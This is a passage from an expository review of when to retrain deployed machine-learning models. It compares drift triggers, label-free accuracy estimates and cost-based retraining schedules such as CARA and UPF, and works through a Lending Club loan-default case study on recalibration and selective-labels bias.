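Modyn also assumes that every example arrives with its label. The trigger needs no labels, but the training that follows does. This makes no difference for school portraits, whose labels are known at once. An early alarm would be less useful to a lender whose labels take two years to arrive, because the lender could retrain only on loans at least two years old, most of which predate the change.

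The developers list several other open questions, including how often to check, how large the windows should be and which model should supply the embeddings. Each retraining changes the embeddings, so a distance of 0.05 may not represent the same amount of change in the inputs before and after retraining.

### A trigger based on divergence

Shikhman (2026), in *Entropy-Triggered Retraining as Nonequilibrium Entropy Production in Deployed Machine Learning Systems*, tested a different distance, the Kullback–Leibler divergence. For each recent input, the trigger estimates how common such inputs are now and how common they were in the reference data, then divides the first by the second. The divergence is the average logarithm of this ratio. If a lender's applicants used to come equally from three cities and now all come from one, the ratio is 3 and the divergence is about 1.1. Shikhman motivates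 the measure with the physics of systems that drift away from equilibrium, but the trigger uses only this estimate and an alarm rule.

The alarm rule keeps a running average of the divergence, in which a value from 50 steps ago counts half as much as the newest. It fires when the divergence rises more than two standard deviations above that average. Because this is another relative rule, a slow enough drift could raise the average along with the divergence and never set off the alarm.

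Shikhman applied the trigger to simple classifiers in four domains and compared it with retraining at every step, which Shikhman calls daily retraining. The table gives the log loss, which penalizes low probabilities on the correct answer. Lower is better, and a model that always predicts 50% scores 0.693.

| Data | Loss, daily retraining | Loss, divergence trigger | Triggered retrainings (share of daily) |
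|---|---|---|---|
| Simulated drift | 0.5587 | 0.5613 | 30 (15%) |
| US stock market | 0.6984 | 0.7016 | 90 (2.0%) |
| Wikipedia page views | 0.6455 | 0.6377 | 68 (2.7%) |
| Heartbeat recordings | 0.1293 | 0.3224 | 76 (1.5%) |

The trigger did about as well as daily retraining on the simulated data and slightly better on the Wikipedia data, with far fewer retrainings on both. We can learn little about retraining from the stock market result, because both policies did worse than a model that always answers 50%, so there was no predictive skill for retraining to preserve.

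When the model had to classify heartbeats as normal or abnormal, the trigger's loss was two and a half times as high. Shikhman attributes this to differences between patients, which dominated the estimated divergence and hid the changes that mattered for the diagnosis.

The study also tested performance-triggered retraining, which applied the same alarm rule to the model's loss and assumed that labels were available. Shikhman reports the results only in graphs for the Wikipedia data, so the study doesn't show whether a trigger with labels would have detected the failure on the heartbeat data.

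### Harmless alarms and missed failures

The main objection to all these triggers is that the distance between old and new inputs doesn't measure how much worse the model has become. *On the Reliable Detection of Concept Drift from Streaming Unlabeled Data* (2017) argues that such detectors raise many false alarms because they ignore the classifier. Its method counts the cases that fall in the region where the classifier is uncertain, which makes it similar to the confidence-based estimates.

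Two experiments from 2026 quantify the objection. In *Label-Free Performance Monitoring of Wireless Foundation Models*, Darabi, Jalali and colleagues (2026) simulated a model that estimates how the surroundings have altered a radio signal on its way to a base station. They compared three detectors. The first measured drift in the inputs, and the second measured drift in the model's activations, the internal values from which embeddings come. The third estimated the model's error directly by hiding some of the known pilot symbols and checking how well the model reconstructed them. All three had a false-alarm rate of 5% on one familiar type of radio channel.

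On a type of channel that the model had never trained on, its error was 0.99 to 1.09 times the usual level, but the activation detector still flagged 59% of the windows. The input detector flagged 43% of windows from a channel where the model did better than usual, and only 13% of windows from a channel where its error had grown severely. The table shows the alarm rates over all conditions. A window counts as harmful if the error was at least 1.5 times the usual level, and harmless if at most 1.2 times.

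| Detector | Alarms on harmful windows | Alarms on harmless windows |
|---|---|---|
| Error on hidden pilots | 82% | 9% |
| Drift in activations | 58% | 34% |
| Drift in inputs | 38% | 31% |

If harmful and harmless windows were equally common, about 45% of the input detector's alarms would trigger needless retraining. When Darabi and colleagues averaged over five windows, the error monitor improved, flagging 96% of harmful windows and 8% of harmless ones, but the two drift detectors got worse, flagging 60% and 53% of harmless windows. These rates come from one simulated run with a small model. The error monitor also depends on pilots, and fraud and loan models have no equivalent.

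Badea, Rotaru and colleagues (2026), in *Detectable, Task-Relevant, or Harmful?*, showed how an embedding can change without affecting a classifier's output. Their two chest X-ray classifiers compute a few disease scores, each a weighted sum of the 1,024 numbers in an embedding. Many changes to the embedding cancel out in these sums. Moving the embedding along any of 1,013 of its 1,024 independent directions leaves every score unchanged.

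The researchers shifted the embeddings of 2,000 X-rays in directions that left the classifiers' answers unchanged, using three different amounts for each of two classifiers. A detector using MMD on the embeddings raised an alarm in all six cases, while the same detector applied to the disease scores raised none. Modyn's trigger also applies MMD to embeddings, so it could start an unnecessary retraining in the same situation.

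Badea and colleagues also altered the X-rays in 30 ways, such as blurring or darkening them, and tried to predict how much each change would worsen the Brier score, the average squared error of the predicted probabilities. The shift in the average predicted probability was the best predictor, while neither of the two embedding distances did better than always guessing the average harm. The result depends on how harm is defined, however, because MMD on embeddings ranked best for predicting losses in AUROC and F1. Both classifiers also fell short of the quality standard the researchers had set beforehand, so better ones might behave differently.

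### The case for input triggers

Some important changes don't show up in a performance score. Kore, Abbasi Bavil and colleagues (2024), in *Empirical data drift detection experiments on real-world medical imaging data*, studied 239,235 chest X-rays from a hospital group in Ontario and tracked a classifier for 14 findings through the first wave of COVID-19. The classifier's average AUROC barely moved, but an MMD test on the images and the classifier's outputs detected the change after a delay. If a new disease isn't among a classifier's categories, a steady score on the existing categories doesn't show that the disease needs to be added.

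Input triggers also suit fields where labels are scarce, such as malware detection. Berruz Chungata and colleagues compared three detectors, including the MMD trigger, on five families of malicious Android programs and four types of classifier. All three gave nearly the same accuracy as retraining at every batch, with far fewer trainings. But the researchers had advantages that an antivirus company would lack, since they tuned the classifiers on the test data and trained each new classifier on labelled programs from the batch on which they then scored it.

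Kore and colleagues suggest using the alarm as a reason to collect labels, not as proof that the model has failed. A hospital would then pay radiologists to label images only after the inputs had changed. The test needs many images to detect a change. With 500 images it never detected a rise in the share of male patients, and with 4,000 it detected one only when the rise reached 40%. A large radiology provider takes 4,000 chest X-rays in days, but a small one may need months.

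Checking an alarm can take only a few labels. If a model used to be right 90% of the time, 200 randomly chosen cases with fresh labels are enough to estimate its accuracy to within about 4 points. That is precise enough to distinguish a 10-point fall from a harmless change, and it costs less than validating an unnecessary new model.

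## Weighing a forecast gain in accuracy against the cost of retraining

After confirming a fall in accuracy with a few labels, the operator still has to forecast how many mistakes the old model and a new one would each make, and weigh the difference against the cost of retraining.

### Putting both costs on one scale

Regol, Schwinn and colleagues combined the two costs in *When to retrain a machine learning model*. They divide time into T periods, such as months, and define:

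total cost = α × number of retrainings + sum of the error rates in all T periods

The error rate in each period is that of the model in use. The cost ratio α is the cost of one retraining divided by the cost of getting every prediction in one period wrong. Suppose a fraud team scores 10,000 payments a month and each wrong score costs it $5 on average. Getting every score wrong for a month would cost $50,000. If one retraining costs $5,000, α is 0.1. The retraining then breaks even if it cuts the error rate by ten percentage points for one month or five for two months.

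Suppose a newly trained model gets 10% of cases wrong in its first month, and its error rate rises by 4 percentage points each month after that. The team has a new model at the start of month 1 and plans four months ahead, with α = 0.1.

| Retrain at the start of | Error rates, months 1–4 | Sum of errors | Retraining cost | Total cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Never | 10%, 14%, 18%, 22% | 0.64 | 0 | 0.64 |
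| Month 2 | 10%, 10%, 14%, 18% | 0.52 | 0.10 | 0.62 |
| Month 3 | 10%, 14%, 10%, 14% | 0.48 | 0.10 | 0.58 |
| Month 4 | 10%, 14%, 18%, 10% | 0.52 | 0.10 | 0.62 |
| Any two of these months | 10% three times, 14% once | 0.44 | 0.20 | 0.64 |
| All three months | 10% every month | 0.40 | 0.30 | 0.70 |

The best schedule retrains once, midway through the period, and saves $3,000 compared with never retraining. Retraining twice saves nothing, because the added accuracy is worth only as much as the added retraining costs.

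In one respect, the formula overstates the savings from retraining. Regol and colleagues train the new model on a period's data and score it on other examples from the same period. In practice, a team would have to wait for that period's data and labels, so the new model would be deployed later and save less.

The value of α is often a guess. *Retraining as Approximate Bayesian Inference* (2026) gives an example in which engineers' time and the risk of a bad release come to about $1,000 per retraining, and a stale model costs $500 a day. Retraining is then worthwhile if the model would otherwise stay stale for more than two days. The paper advises doubling and halving each figure to see whether the decision changes. In the four-month example, one retraining is still best at α = 0.05, but at α = 0.2 the team should never retrain.

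An operator who can't assign a cost to mistakes can set a budget for updates instead. *RCCDA* (2025) chooses updates to minimise a model's loss while keeping their average cost below a fixed limit.

### An upper limit on the number of retrainings

Regol and colleagues also give a quick check on how many retrainings could be worthwhile:

best number of retrainings ≤ T − √(α/L)

L is the most that training the model one period later can change its error rate on any one period's data. In the example, the error rates of models trained a month apart always differ by 4 percentage points on the same month's data, so L = 0.04. The limit is 4 − √(0.1/0.04) ≈ 2.4, which allows at most two retrainings.

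The proof bounds the benefit of each additional retraining. A new model can help only in the periods that remain, and in each of them its error is lower than the old model's by at most L times the number of periods between their training dates. After r retrainings, another one can therefore reduce the sum of errors by at most L(T − r)². Once that bound is less than α, another retraining can't be worthwhile.

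The formula can fail when the cost of retraining is low. Suppose there is only one period, the old model would get 50% of cases wrong, a new one would get 10% wrong, and α is 0.1. The total cost is 0.2 with retraining and 0.5 with the old model. But L is 0.4, so the limit is 0.5 retrainings, which seems to rule out retraining. The proof supports only a slightly weaker limit, the formula's result rounded up to the next whole number, which allows one retraining here and three in the four-month example.

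Nobody knows L in advance, because it depends on future data. Regol and colleagues used the largest difference they had observed in each dataset. On one simulated dataset, the limit ruled out retraining only when α was above 0.96, although the best schedule included no retraining once α reached about 0.5. The check can therefore save an operator some unnecessary planning, but it can't determine when to retrain.

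### CARA: measuring the cost of an old model

Mahadevan and Mathioudakis (2023), in *Cost-Effective Retraining of Machine Learning Models*, focus on the cases a model is about to face. In their example, a property firm's customers ask only about mansions. If studio apartment prices change, a drift detector that monitors all sales may raise an alarm, but retraining would hardly improve the answers customers receive.

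The cost-aware retraining algorithm, CARA, needs recent labelled cases and a batch of new unlabelled cases, called queries. It calculates each query's staleness cost by multiplying the old model's error on each labelled case by that case's similarity to the query, then averaging the results. Suppose there are two labelled sales, a mansion and a studio, and a query about another mansion has a similarity of 0.9 to the first and 0.1 to the second. The query's staleness cost is 0.9/2 = 0.45 if the model got only the mansion wrong, and 0.1/2 = 0.05 if it got only the studio wrong.

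CARA adds up these costs for all queries. It then repeats the calculation with labelled cases from the time of training and subtracts the result, so that only the increase counts. The operator expresses the price of retraining in the same unit, as the number of wrong answers that would be equally costly. CARA has three variants:

- **Threshold:** retrain when the current batch's staleness cost reaches a limit.
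- **Cumulative:** retrain when the staleness costs since the last retraining add up to a limit.
- **Periodic:** retrain at a fixed interval.

CARA chooses the limit or the interval by replaying an earlier stretch of labelled data and finding the value that would have had the lowest cost. It then keeps that value, even if the pattern of drift changes.

Mahadevan and Mathioudakis split three real datasets into 100 batches each and used the first 25 for this search. The table shows each policy's extra cost over the best possible schedule, averaged over a range of retraining costs, with the average number of retrainings in brackets. ADWIN is a drift detector that compares older and newer data in a stream.

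| Prediction task | CARA, threshold | ADWIN | Never retrain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rise or fall in electricity prices | 8% (2.4) | 286% (20) | 17% |
| Flight delays | 6% (27.7) | 86% (24) | 141% |
| Type of forest | 26% (16.6) | 74% (43.2) | 189% |

These costs favour CARA because they use its own estimate of staleness rather than the model's actual mistakes. ADWIN gave more accurate predictions on all three datasets, by 2 to 14 percentage points. On the forest-type dataset, its models were right 80% of the time, compared with 66% for CARA's. Whether ADWIN's extra retrainings were worthwhile depends on how well the staleness cost reflects real mistakes.

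The subtraction is CARA's weak point. CARA has no new model to test, so it assumes a new model would do as well now as the old model did on data from its training period. If the task has become harder, for example because the labels have become noisier, both the old model and a new one would make more mistakes, but CARA would count the whole increase in the old model's errors as a reason to retrain. CARA also needs labels for the current batch, so it doesn't suit tasks with a long label delay.

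### UPF: forecasting the missing scores

Regol and colleagues forecast the new model's performance as well as the old one's. Their method, the Uncertainty-Performance Forecaster (UPF), fills in the missing entries of the performance matrix, using error rates instead of accuracies:

1. The operator trains models on several past periods and scores each one on later periods with labels. In the main experiments, seven past periods provided 21 scores.
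2. A small linear regression learns to predict these scores from the training period, the test period, the gap between them and a measure of how far the average inputs have recently moved. Only the last of these describes the data, and it needs no labels.
3. UPF turns each forecast into a range of possible error rates. If it forecasts 18% with a standard deviation of 3 points, the true rate should lie between about 12% and 24%.
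4. It adds up the possible costs of retraining now and of keeping the old model, including the cost of later decisions made by the same rule.
5. It compares the 95th percentiles of the two totals and chooses the lower one. When new labelled data arrive, it fits the regression again.

Comparing costs at the 95th percentile favours the safer choice. Suppose keeping the old model would probably cost 0.50 but has a 1 in 20 chance of costing more than 0.70, while retraining would probably cost 0.52 and has a 1 in 20 chance of costing more than 0.62. UPF retrains because 0.62 is lower than 0.70, even though keeping the old model is more likely to be cheaper.

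In the published version, however, UPF assumes that every forecast has the same spread and that the forecasts are independent. Both totals add up the same number of forecasts, so they have nearly the same spread, and using the 95th percentile should rarely change the decision. Compared with a version that used the median, the 95th percentile lowered costs on five of six datasets, by 0.3% to 4%, and raised them by 0.7% on the sixth.

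The forecast takes a fraction of a millisecond. Training and scoring the past models takes more compute, unless the operator has kept them from earlier retrainings. When Regol and colleagues tried UPF with only two past periods, the threshold version of CARA cost 2.7 times as much as UPF on one simulated dataset, but slightly less on electricity prices.

### Results on seven datasets

Each test ran for eight periods. The models were boosted trees, except on wildlife photographs, where the researchers searched among 188 pretrained vision models at each period. They varied α from zero up to the value at which even the best possible schedule would stop retraining. The score is the area under the total-cost curve over that range, so lower is better. The table gives the best of the three CARA variants for each dataset.

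| Dataset | ADWIN | Best CARA variant | UPF | Best possible |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Electricity prices | 2.810 | 2.715 | 2.578 | 2.422 |
| Flight delays | 2.635 | 2.275 | 2.287 | 2.230 |
| Fake reviews | 0.1298 | 0.1294 | 0.1293 | 0.1275 |
| Top-rated game critiques | 0.3217 | 0.3202 | 0.3189 | 0.3170 |
| Wildlife photographs | 3.737 | 3.753 | 3.050 | 2.497 |
| Simulated covariate shift | 0.4533 | 0.3841 | 0.3829 | 0.3724 |
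| Simulated concept shift | 0.0753 | 0.0726 | 0.0668 | 0.0627 |

UPF has the lowest cost on six of the seven datasets, and CARA is slightly better on flight delays. The two methods differ by less than 1% on four of the seven. UPF is clearly better on electricity prices (5%), simulated concept shift (8%) and wildlife photographs (19%), though the wildlife result comes from only three runs. In a preliminary test on the Yearbook portraits, UPF scored 0.012, compared with 0.020 for the best CARA variant and 0.011 for the best possible schedule.

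The electricity results show how each method responds to the price of retraining.

| Policy | Retrainings at α = 0.1 | Accuracy | Total cost | Retrainings at α = 0.9 | Accuracy | Total cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ADWIN | 1.0 | 70% | 2.47 | 1.0 | 70% | 3.27 |
| CARA, cumulative | 0.33 | 67% | 2.68 | 0 | 65% | 2.78 |
| UPF | 2.5 | 75% | 2.24 | 0.1 | 68% | 2.69 |
| Best possible | 5.6 | 83% | 1.93 | 0 | 66% | 2.68 |

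ADWIN retrains about once whatever the retraining cost α, because its alarm doesn't depend on α. UPF retrains more often when α is lower, but at low α it still retrains less than half as often as the best schedule, and its cost is 16% higher.

At α = 0.9, neither CARA nor the best schedule ever retrains, so their costs should be equal. The table lists 2.78 and 2.68, so the averages may come from different runs. This unexplained gap is as large as UPF's lead over CARA at the same α, so that lead is weak evidence that UPF is better.

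Regol and colleagues also tested the methods with wrong values of α. Only a large error raised UPF's cost by more than 1%, and overestimating α did more harm than underestimating it. They used the game critiques, where ADWIN and UPF already differ by less than 1%. The test can't show whether a wrong α would matter more on electricity prices or wildlife photographs than on game critiques.

### How accurate a label-free estimate would have to be

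CARA and UPF both learn from past models that operators have scored with labels, so when labels arrive late, UPF has to forecast further ahead. Regol and colleagues suggest that label-free estimates could strengthen their method. These estimates apply to existing models and data that have already arrived, so the operator would still need forecasts for the coming periods and for the new model.

In the four-month example, the fraud team has to decide at the start of month 3 whether to retrain. The old model would get 18% and 22% of cases wrong in the last two months, and a new one 10% and 14%. Retraining would reduce the sum of the monthly error rates by 0.16 and cost 0.10, so it is the right choice. If the team underestimates the gain by more than 3 points a month, it will wrongly keep the old model, but an overestimate would do no harm. If the retraining cost were α = 0.2, keeping the old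 model would be right, and overestimating the gain by more than 2 points a month would lead to a needless retraining.

The requirement is stricter if the team extends a trend. Suppose it knows that the error rate was 10% in month 1, and a label-free method estimates 13% for month 2, when the true rate is 14%. A straight line through 10% and 13% gives 16% and 19% for months 3 and 4, which is 2 and 3 points too low. The one-point underestimate in month 2 therefore makes the total gain five points too low. In this example, the decision changes if the estimate for month 2 is more than 1.2 points too low.

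The best label-free methods come close to that precision when their assumptions hold. On the census data, reweighted confidence-based estimates had an average error of about 0.9 points for a model with 80% accuracy. The team would need about 3,200 true labels to measure a 14% error rate to within 1.2 points. But concept shift tends to make label-free estimates overstate the old model's accuracy. The team would then underestimate the gain from retraining and keep a failing model, which is the more expensive mistake in this example.

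The gain from retraining depends only on the difference in accuracy between the old and new models, so an estimate that is 5 points too low for both does not change it. A wrong decision loses only the difference between retraining and not retraining. If retraining would reduce total error by 0.11 at a cost equivalent to 0.10, a team that fails to retrain loses 0.01. Labels are therefore most valuable when the decision is close but the amounts at stake are large.

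Regol and colleagues tested the effect of worse forecasts by replacing their regression with a model that overfits, then adding noise. Together, these changes raised the total cost by about 2% on electricity prices, 3% on flight delays and 9% on simulated concept shift. In the last case, a small loss of forecasting accuracy combined with a consistent bias could raise the cost suddenly. The forecasts still used labelled scores, so the test doesn't measure how well UPF would work with label-free estimates.

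### Systems that combine estimates with costs

Researchers have built several parts of a system that would weigh label-free estimates against the cost of retraining. *Incremental Uncertainty-aware Performance Monitoring with Active Labeling Intervention* (2025) describes an estimator that also measures its own uncertainty and triggers labeling only when that uncertainty exceeds a limit. A rule like UPF's could use both the estimate and its uncertainty. To help decide when to train the new model, *When to Retrain after Drift* (2026) presents CALIPER, a test that uses only the data to estimate how many examples must arrive after a drift before retraining is worthwhile. On four datasets and three types of model, retraining on the amount of data CALIPER chose matched or beat the best of three fixed amounts.

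*Cost-sensitive retraining via posterior learning debt* (Katz, 2026) compares the deployed model with a shadow model that keeps learning from new data. The further apart the two models are, the more the deployed one is probably losing by not being updated. One of the paper's rules converts this distance into an expected loss for the next period and retrains when the loss exceeds the retraining cost. In the four-month example, such a rule would wait too long. At the start of month 3, the gain for that month is only 0.08, so the rule would retrain in month 4 and incur a cost of 0.62 instead of 0.58.

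In simulations with drift, this rule beat a tuned retraining schedule in 67 of 72 settings. But it beat CUSUM, a standard test that adds up small losses until they pass a limit, in only six. A simpler rule, which retrained when the distance passed a tuned threshold, beat the schedule in all 72 settings and CUSUM in 58. Both rules need labels because the shadow model learns from five labelled examples per period. The simulated models were also simple enough for Katz to calculate the distance exactly, which isn't possible for most large networks.

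*Drift-to-Action Controllers* (Lamaakal, Yahyati and colleagues, 2026) describes Drift2Act, a controller that takes into account the cost of each response to drift. It estimates the type of drift from changes in embeddings and in the model's uncertainty, along with delayed labels. It then labels a small random sample of recent cases and calculates an upper bound on the current error rate. If the bound is below a limit, the controller chooses low-cost responses such as recalibration. If it is above the limit, the controller hands cases to people and may retrain the model or return to an earlier one.

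The controller's objective adds the model's mistakes to the costs of the controller's actions, much like the formula with α. However, its safety check depends on how badly the old model might be doing, and a new model might do no better. With few labels, the bound can also exceed the limit when the model is performing acceptably, so money saved on labels may be spent on unnecessary responses.

Other systems learn from experience when to update. In *Multi-objective drift-aware MLOps agent for model retraining*, the system's reward is the improvement in a flight-delay model's F1 score minus the measured running time of each update. The system spent 88% less time on updates than a fixed schedule and raised F1 from 0.17 to 0.21. But predicting a delay for every flight would give an F1 of about 0.30, so the model had little skill for updates to preserve.

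*Retrain, Alert, or Rollback?* (Sadeghian, Shafaei et al., 2026) tests a policy that can retrain a model, alert staff or restore an earlier version. Across 13 data streams, frequent retraining worked best when its cost was low. At higher costs, the new policy beat drift-triggered retraining, a fixed schedule and no response on four streams, in each case only within a limited range of costs. The policy needs labels to measure accuracy, but it can respond to corrupted inputs immediately.

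Among methods that don't need human labels, some video systems come closest to weighing the gain in accuracy against the computing that retraining takes. *DIALER* (Ryu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes systems that run a small model on servers near street or vehicle cameras. A large "teacher" model labels some recent frames, and the system uses short trial runs to estimate how much accuracy retraining would add and how much computing it would take. One such system, Ekya, uses these estimates to divide the available computing among several cameras. The estimated gain depends on the accuracy of the teacher's labels, and the teacher may fail on the same unfamiliar scenes as the small model.

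The estimate also takes a lot of computing. Labelling, trial runs and retraining together use 3.3 to 9 times as much computing as the predictions. Ryu and colleagues compared four such systems with a compact pretrained vision model that never retrained. The frozen model was up to 16% more accurate and used 47% to 89% less GPU time. Its average accuracy was 88.8%, but it mistook 41% of trucks for cars. Their solution uses some of the saved computing to recheck doubtful cases, which improved accuracy on rare classes by up to 14% without retraining the main model.

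## Choosing between recalibrating, retraining and waiting: a loan default model

Regol and colleagues' cost formula compares retraining with leaving the model alone, but an operator usually has other options. Suppose an alarm goes off and a lender confirms that its model now predicts defaults badly. The alarm could have several causes. A recession may have doubled every borrower's risk, so the model still ranks applicants correctly but all its probabilities are too low. The software that supplies applicants' incomes may have failed, in which case an engineer should repair it. Or different traits may now separate good borrowers from bad ones, in which case the lender needs a new model but may have made too few loans since the change to train one.

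### Recalibration

Recalibration adjusts a model's predicted probabilities without retraining it. Like CBPE, it fits a calibrator to labelled cases, but the lender then uses the corrected probabilities to make decisions. A common method, isotonic regression, sorts recent loans with known outcomes by score, then fits their default rates with a step function that never decreases as the score rises. It can give two applicants with different scores the same probability, but it can't reverse their order.

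Recalibration can't help a model that ranks the wrong people as risky. Its value also depends on how the lender uses the probabilities. A lender that approves everyone with a risk below 15% will approve different people after recalibration, while one that lends to the safest 1,000 applicants will approve almost the same people.

### Nine years of loans and four possible actions

Rahman and Tabassum (2026), in *Modeling and Controlling Deployment Reliability under Temporal Distribution Shift*, compared these remedies on 1.35 million loans from Lending Club, the American platform whose loans Solozobov also used. They trained boosted trees on loans issued through 2009, using ten inputs such as income and credit score, and tested them on loans from each year from 2010 to 2018. After each year, a policy chose an action for the following years. They set the cost of each action at 0 for doing nothing,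 1 for recalibrating, 5 for retraining on the latest three years, and 6 for both recalibrating and retraining.

They judged the policies partly by how steady the model's reliability was, because a sudden jump can force a bank's risk committee to approve new cut-offs. Reliability has two parts. The first is AUROC, which measures how well the model ranks borrowers by risk. The second is the calibration error. To calculate it, they grouped loans into 15 bands of stated probability, measured the gap between stated and actual default rates in each band, and averaged the gaps, giving more weight to bands with more loans. The measure of instability is then:

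volatility = average over successive years of (|change in AUROC| + |change in calibration error|)

If AUROC falls from 64% to 61% and the calibration error rises from 2 to 4 points, that year contributes 3 + 2 = 5 points to the volatility. An improvement of the same size also contributes 5, so Rahman and Tabassum also report a downside volatility, which counts only the years when reliability worsened. Neither measure shows whether a model is good, because a model that is equally bad every year has a volatility of zero.

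Their main controller starts from a drift score that compares each year's loans with those of recent years. Half of the score is the average Kolmogorov–Smirnov distance of the numeric inputs. The other half is the average Jensen–Shannon divergence of the categorical inputs, such as the borrower's state. This divergence is zero when every category has the same share as before, and it grows as the shares move apart. The controller then follows these rules:

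- If the drift score is low, do nothing.
- If it is moderate, recalibrate only if the calibration error is above a limit.
- If it is severe, retrain, and also recalibrate if the calibration error is too high or AUROC too low.

Because the controller checks drift first, it does nothing when the correct answers change but the inputs don't, even if the labels show that the model is failing. It also retrains after severe drift that hasn't hurt the model's performance.

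A second procedure chose the two drift limits. It tried 69 pairs of limits, which produced 23 different results, and discarded any pair that another beat on both cost and volatility. It then chose the least volatile remaining pair with a cost of at most 15. Rahman and Tabassum compared the resulting controller with three simple policies: never updating, recalibrating every year and retraining every year.

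### What stability cost

The table gives averages over the nine years and includes the cheapest controller that the search kept. Calibration error and both volatilities are in percentage points.

| Policy | AUROC | Calibration error | Volatility | Downside volatility | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Never update | 60.8% | 3.5 | 3.2 | 1.9 | 0 |
| Recalibrate every year | 60.8% | 2.6 | 4.2 | 2.4 | 9 |
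| Cheapest controller | 64.1% | 2.6 | 3.5 | 1.7 | 11 |
| Chosen controller | 64.1% | 3.2 | 2.9 | 1.7 | 12 |
| Retrain every year | 66.1% | 2.5 | 3.1 | 1.4 | 45 |

The chosen controller retrained once and recalibrated twice. It achieved about 60% of annual retraining's gain in AUROC at about a quarter of the cost, with slightly lower volatility. Annual retraining still ranked borrowers better, gave more accurate probabilities and had smaller setbacks. Annual recalibration made the model less steady than leaving it alone, probably because each recalibration also fitted the noise in a single year's loans.

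The two controllers differ by one recalibration. It reduced volatility by 18% but made the probabilities less accurate, raising the average calibration error from 2.6 to 3.2 points. Many lenders would prefer the cheaper controller, which omits that recalibration.

Rahman and Tabassum assumed the cost weights rather than measuring expenses. Unlike the cost ratio α, the weights don't put retraining and wrong predictions on one scale, so the study can't show whether two points of AUROC are worth 33 units of cost. The controller's total is 12, but at the stated weights its one retraining and two recalibrations should cost 7. The other 5 units may be its initial training. If a bank had to validate a recalibrated model as thoroughly as a new one, a recalibration might also cost 5. Annual recalibration would then cost as much as annual retraining, and the controller's total would rise from 12 to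 20.

The controller also benefited from hindsight, since the search for its limits used the same nine years as the test. It beat annual retraining by only 0.2 points of volatility. Rahman and Tabassum estimated the uncertainty by redrawing the nine years at random 1,000 times, and the 95% ranges for the two policies overlap almost completely (2.6 to 6.9 points and 2.8 to 6.6). Random redrawing also scrambles the order of the years, which inflates the changes between them, and the range for the model without updates starts at 3.3, above its measured volatility of 3.2.

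The study also assumes that a lender knows the outcome of every loan made in a year as soon as that year ends. With a three-year label delay, the controller would have chosen its action for 2016 using the outcomes of loans made in 2012.

### Outcomes only for granted loans

*Lending Club loan dataset for granting models* (2024) explains that the dataset contains only granted loans that borrowers had already repaid or defaulted on, about 60% of the original records. A loan from 2018 that the borrower was still repaying on time is therefore missing, so the later years contain mostly loans that ended early, through repayment or default. Part of the apparent drift in those years may come from this filter.

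Refused applicants are a larger gap in the data. *Hidden Tails* (Mansouri, 2026) reports that in 2012 Lending Club issued 53,367 loans with known outcomes and rejected 337,277 applications, which have no outcomes. If the platform had tightened its rules the next year, the granted loans would have looked different even if the applicants had not changed. A drift score based on granted loans can't distinguish a change in the rules from a change in the applicants.

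*Fighting Sampling Bias* (Kozodoi, Lessmann and colleagues, 2024) measured how sampling bias affects performance estimates, using data from Monedo, a lender that made small loans in Spain. Monedo had approved 1,967 applications at random, including ones it would normally refuse. Of these borrowers, 66% fell at least three months behind, compared with 39% of those it had accepted in the usual way. Estimates of a model's AUROC from accepted loans alone were typically off by 12 points.

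The researchers reduced this error to about 1 point by including the refused applicants. Their method takes each refused applicant's probability of default from an earlier model's score and draws a random outcome from that probability. It then calculates performance on accepted and refused applicants together, and averages the result over many draws. In simulations, the method beat the accepted-only estimate even when the researchers badly corrupted the earlier model's scores.

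Retraining on accepted loans carries the bias into the next model, which then determines whose outcomes the lender will see. Kozodoi and colleagues simulated a lender that retrained this way over 500 rounds. Its model accepted more bad borrowers than a model trained on all applicants' outcomes, by an average of 6 percentage points.

Valdrighi, Valera and Raimundo (2026) proved in *Performative Prediction with Selective Labels* that this gap can be as large as the model's settings allow. In their example, every applicant would repay, but the lender accepts only one group, which is 10% of applicants. A model trained on all applicants would treat both groups alike, but one trained only on accepted loans learns to favour the accepted group as strongly as it can. The population doesn't change, so a drift detector would find nothing.

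Lenders often try to fill the gap with reject inference, which means guessing the outcomes of refused applicants and training on the guesses. Kozodoi and colleagues' version recovered about a quarter of the loss in their simulation, and they conclude that reject inference has only modest potential. *The price of a weak shadow variable* (2026) cites a finding by Scarone and Baeza-Yates that repeated retraining with such methods can raise accuracy while recall collapses, so the model catches few of the borrowers who default.

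Mansouri calculates a range for a model's performance instead of a single estimate. The analyst sets a limit on how far the odds of default may differ between refused and accepted applicants with the same inputs. For example, if 20% of accepted applicants of one type default, their odds of default are 1 to 4. Allowing the odds to differ by a factor of two in either direction puts the refused applicants' default rate between 11% and 33%. More data on accepted loans can't narrow this range, but new labels for refused cases can, and some help far more than others. In tests on repaid and defaulted loans whose outcomes Mansouri had hidden, revealing the most informative 16% removed a median of 61% of the uncertainty about a model's largest errors, compared with 16% when the same share was revealed at random. To get such labels, a lender would have to grant some loans that it would normally refuse.

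### Estimating what a repair would recover

Retraining is the wrong response if the data pipeline is broken, because the new model would learn from faulty values. Before current labels arrive, *Counterfactual Model Testing Under Distribution Shift* (Leest, Gerostathopoulos and colleagues, 2026) estimates how much performance each repair would recover. Its main example is a model that predicts which subscribers will leave a music streaming service.

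Suppose the activity columns contain zeros for many subscribers. These subscribers may have stopped listening, which makes them more likely to leave, or the system may have failed to match them with their listening records, in which case their behaviour hasn't changed. Importance weighting, which reweights old cases to match the new inputs, treats both as a real change in behaviour. In a test with real changes, it estimated the model's F1 score to within 1 point. When the matching had failed for half of the subscribers, its estimate was off by 16 points, whereas assuming no change was off by only 9.

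The method of Leest and colleagues works as follows:

1. It starts from older cases with known labels and finds out from the pipeline's logs what has gone wrong, for example that ages are missing for 60% of current cases.
2. It reproduces the fault on the older cases by deleting the same share of ages and filling the gaps exactly as the live system does.
3. It reweights the older cases to match the current mix of customers, using only inputs that the fault has left alone.
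4. It runs the deployed model on the altered cases and scores it against the known labels, which gives an estimate of current performance.
5. It repeats the test with one fault removed. The difference between the two scores is the estimated gain from repairing that fault.

The method covers missing fields, failed matches between tables, outdated summaries, delayed events and changes in how software calculates an input. For these faults, the table gives the average error, in percentage points, of the estimated gain from a repair. The first column gives the error from assuming that a repair gains nothing, which equals the average size of the real effect.

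| Task, fault and measure | Assume no gain | Reproduce the fault | Reproduce the fault and reweight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leaving subscribers, missing data, F1 | 3.25 | 2.36 | 1.55 |
| Leaving subscribers, outdated data, F1 | 1.70 | 1.51 | 1.06 |
| Loan default, missing data, accuracy | 2.62 | 0.98 | 0.81 |
| Loan default, changed calculation, accuracy | 5.49 | 1.29 | 0.57 |

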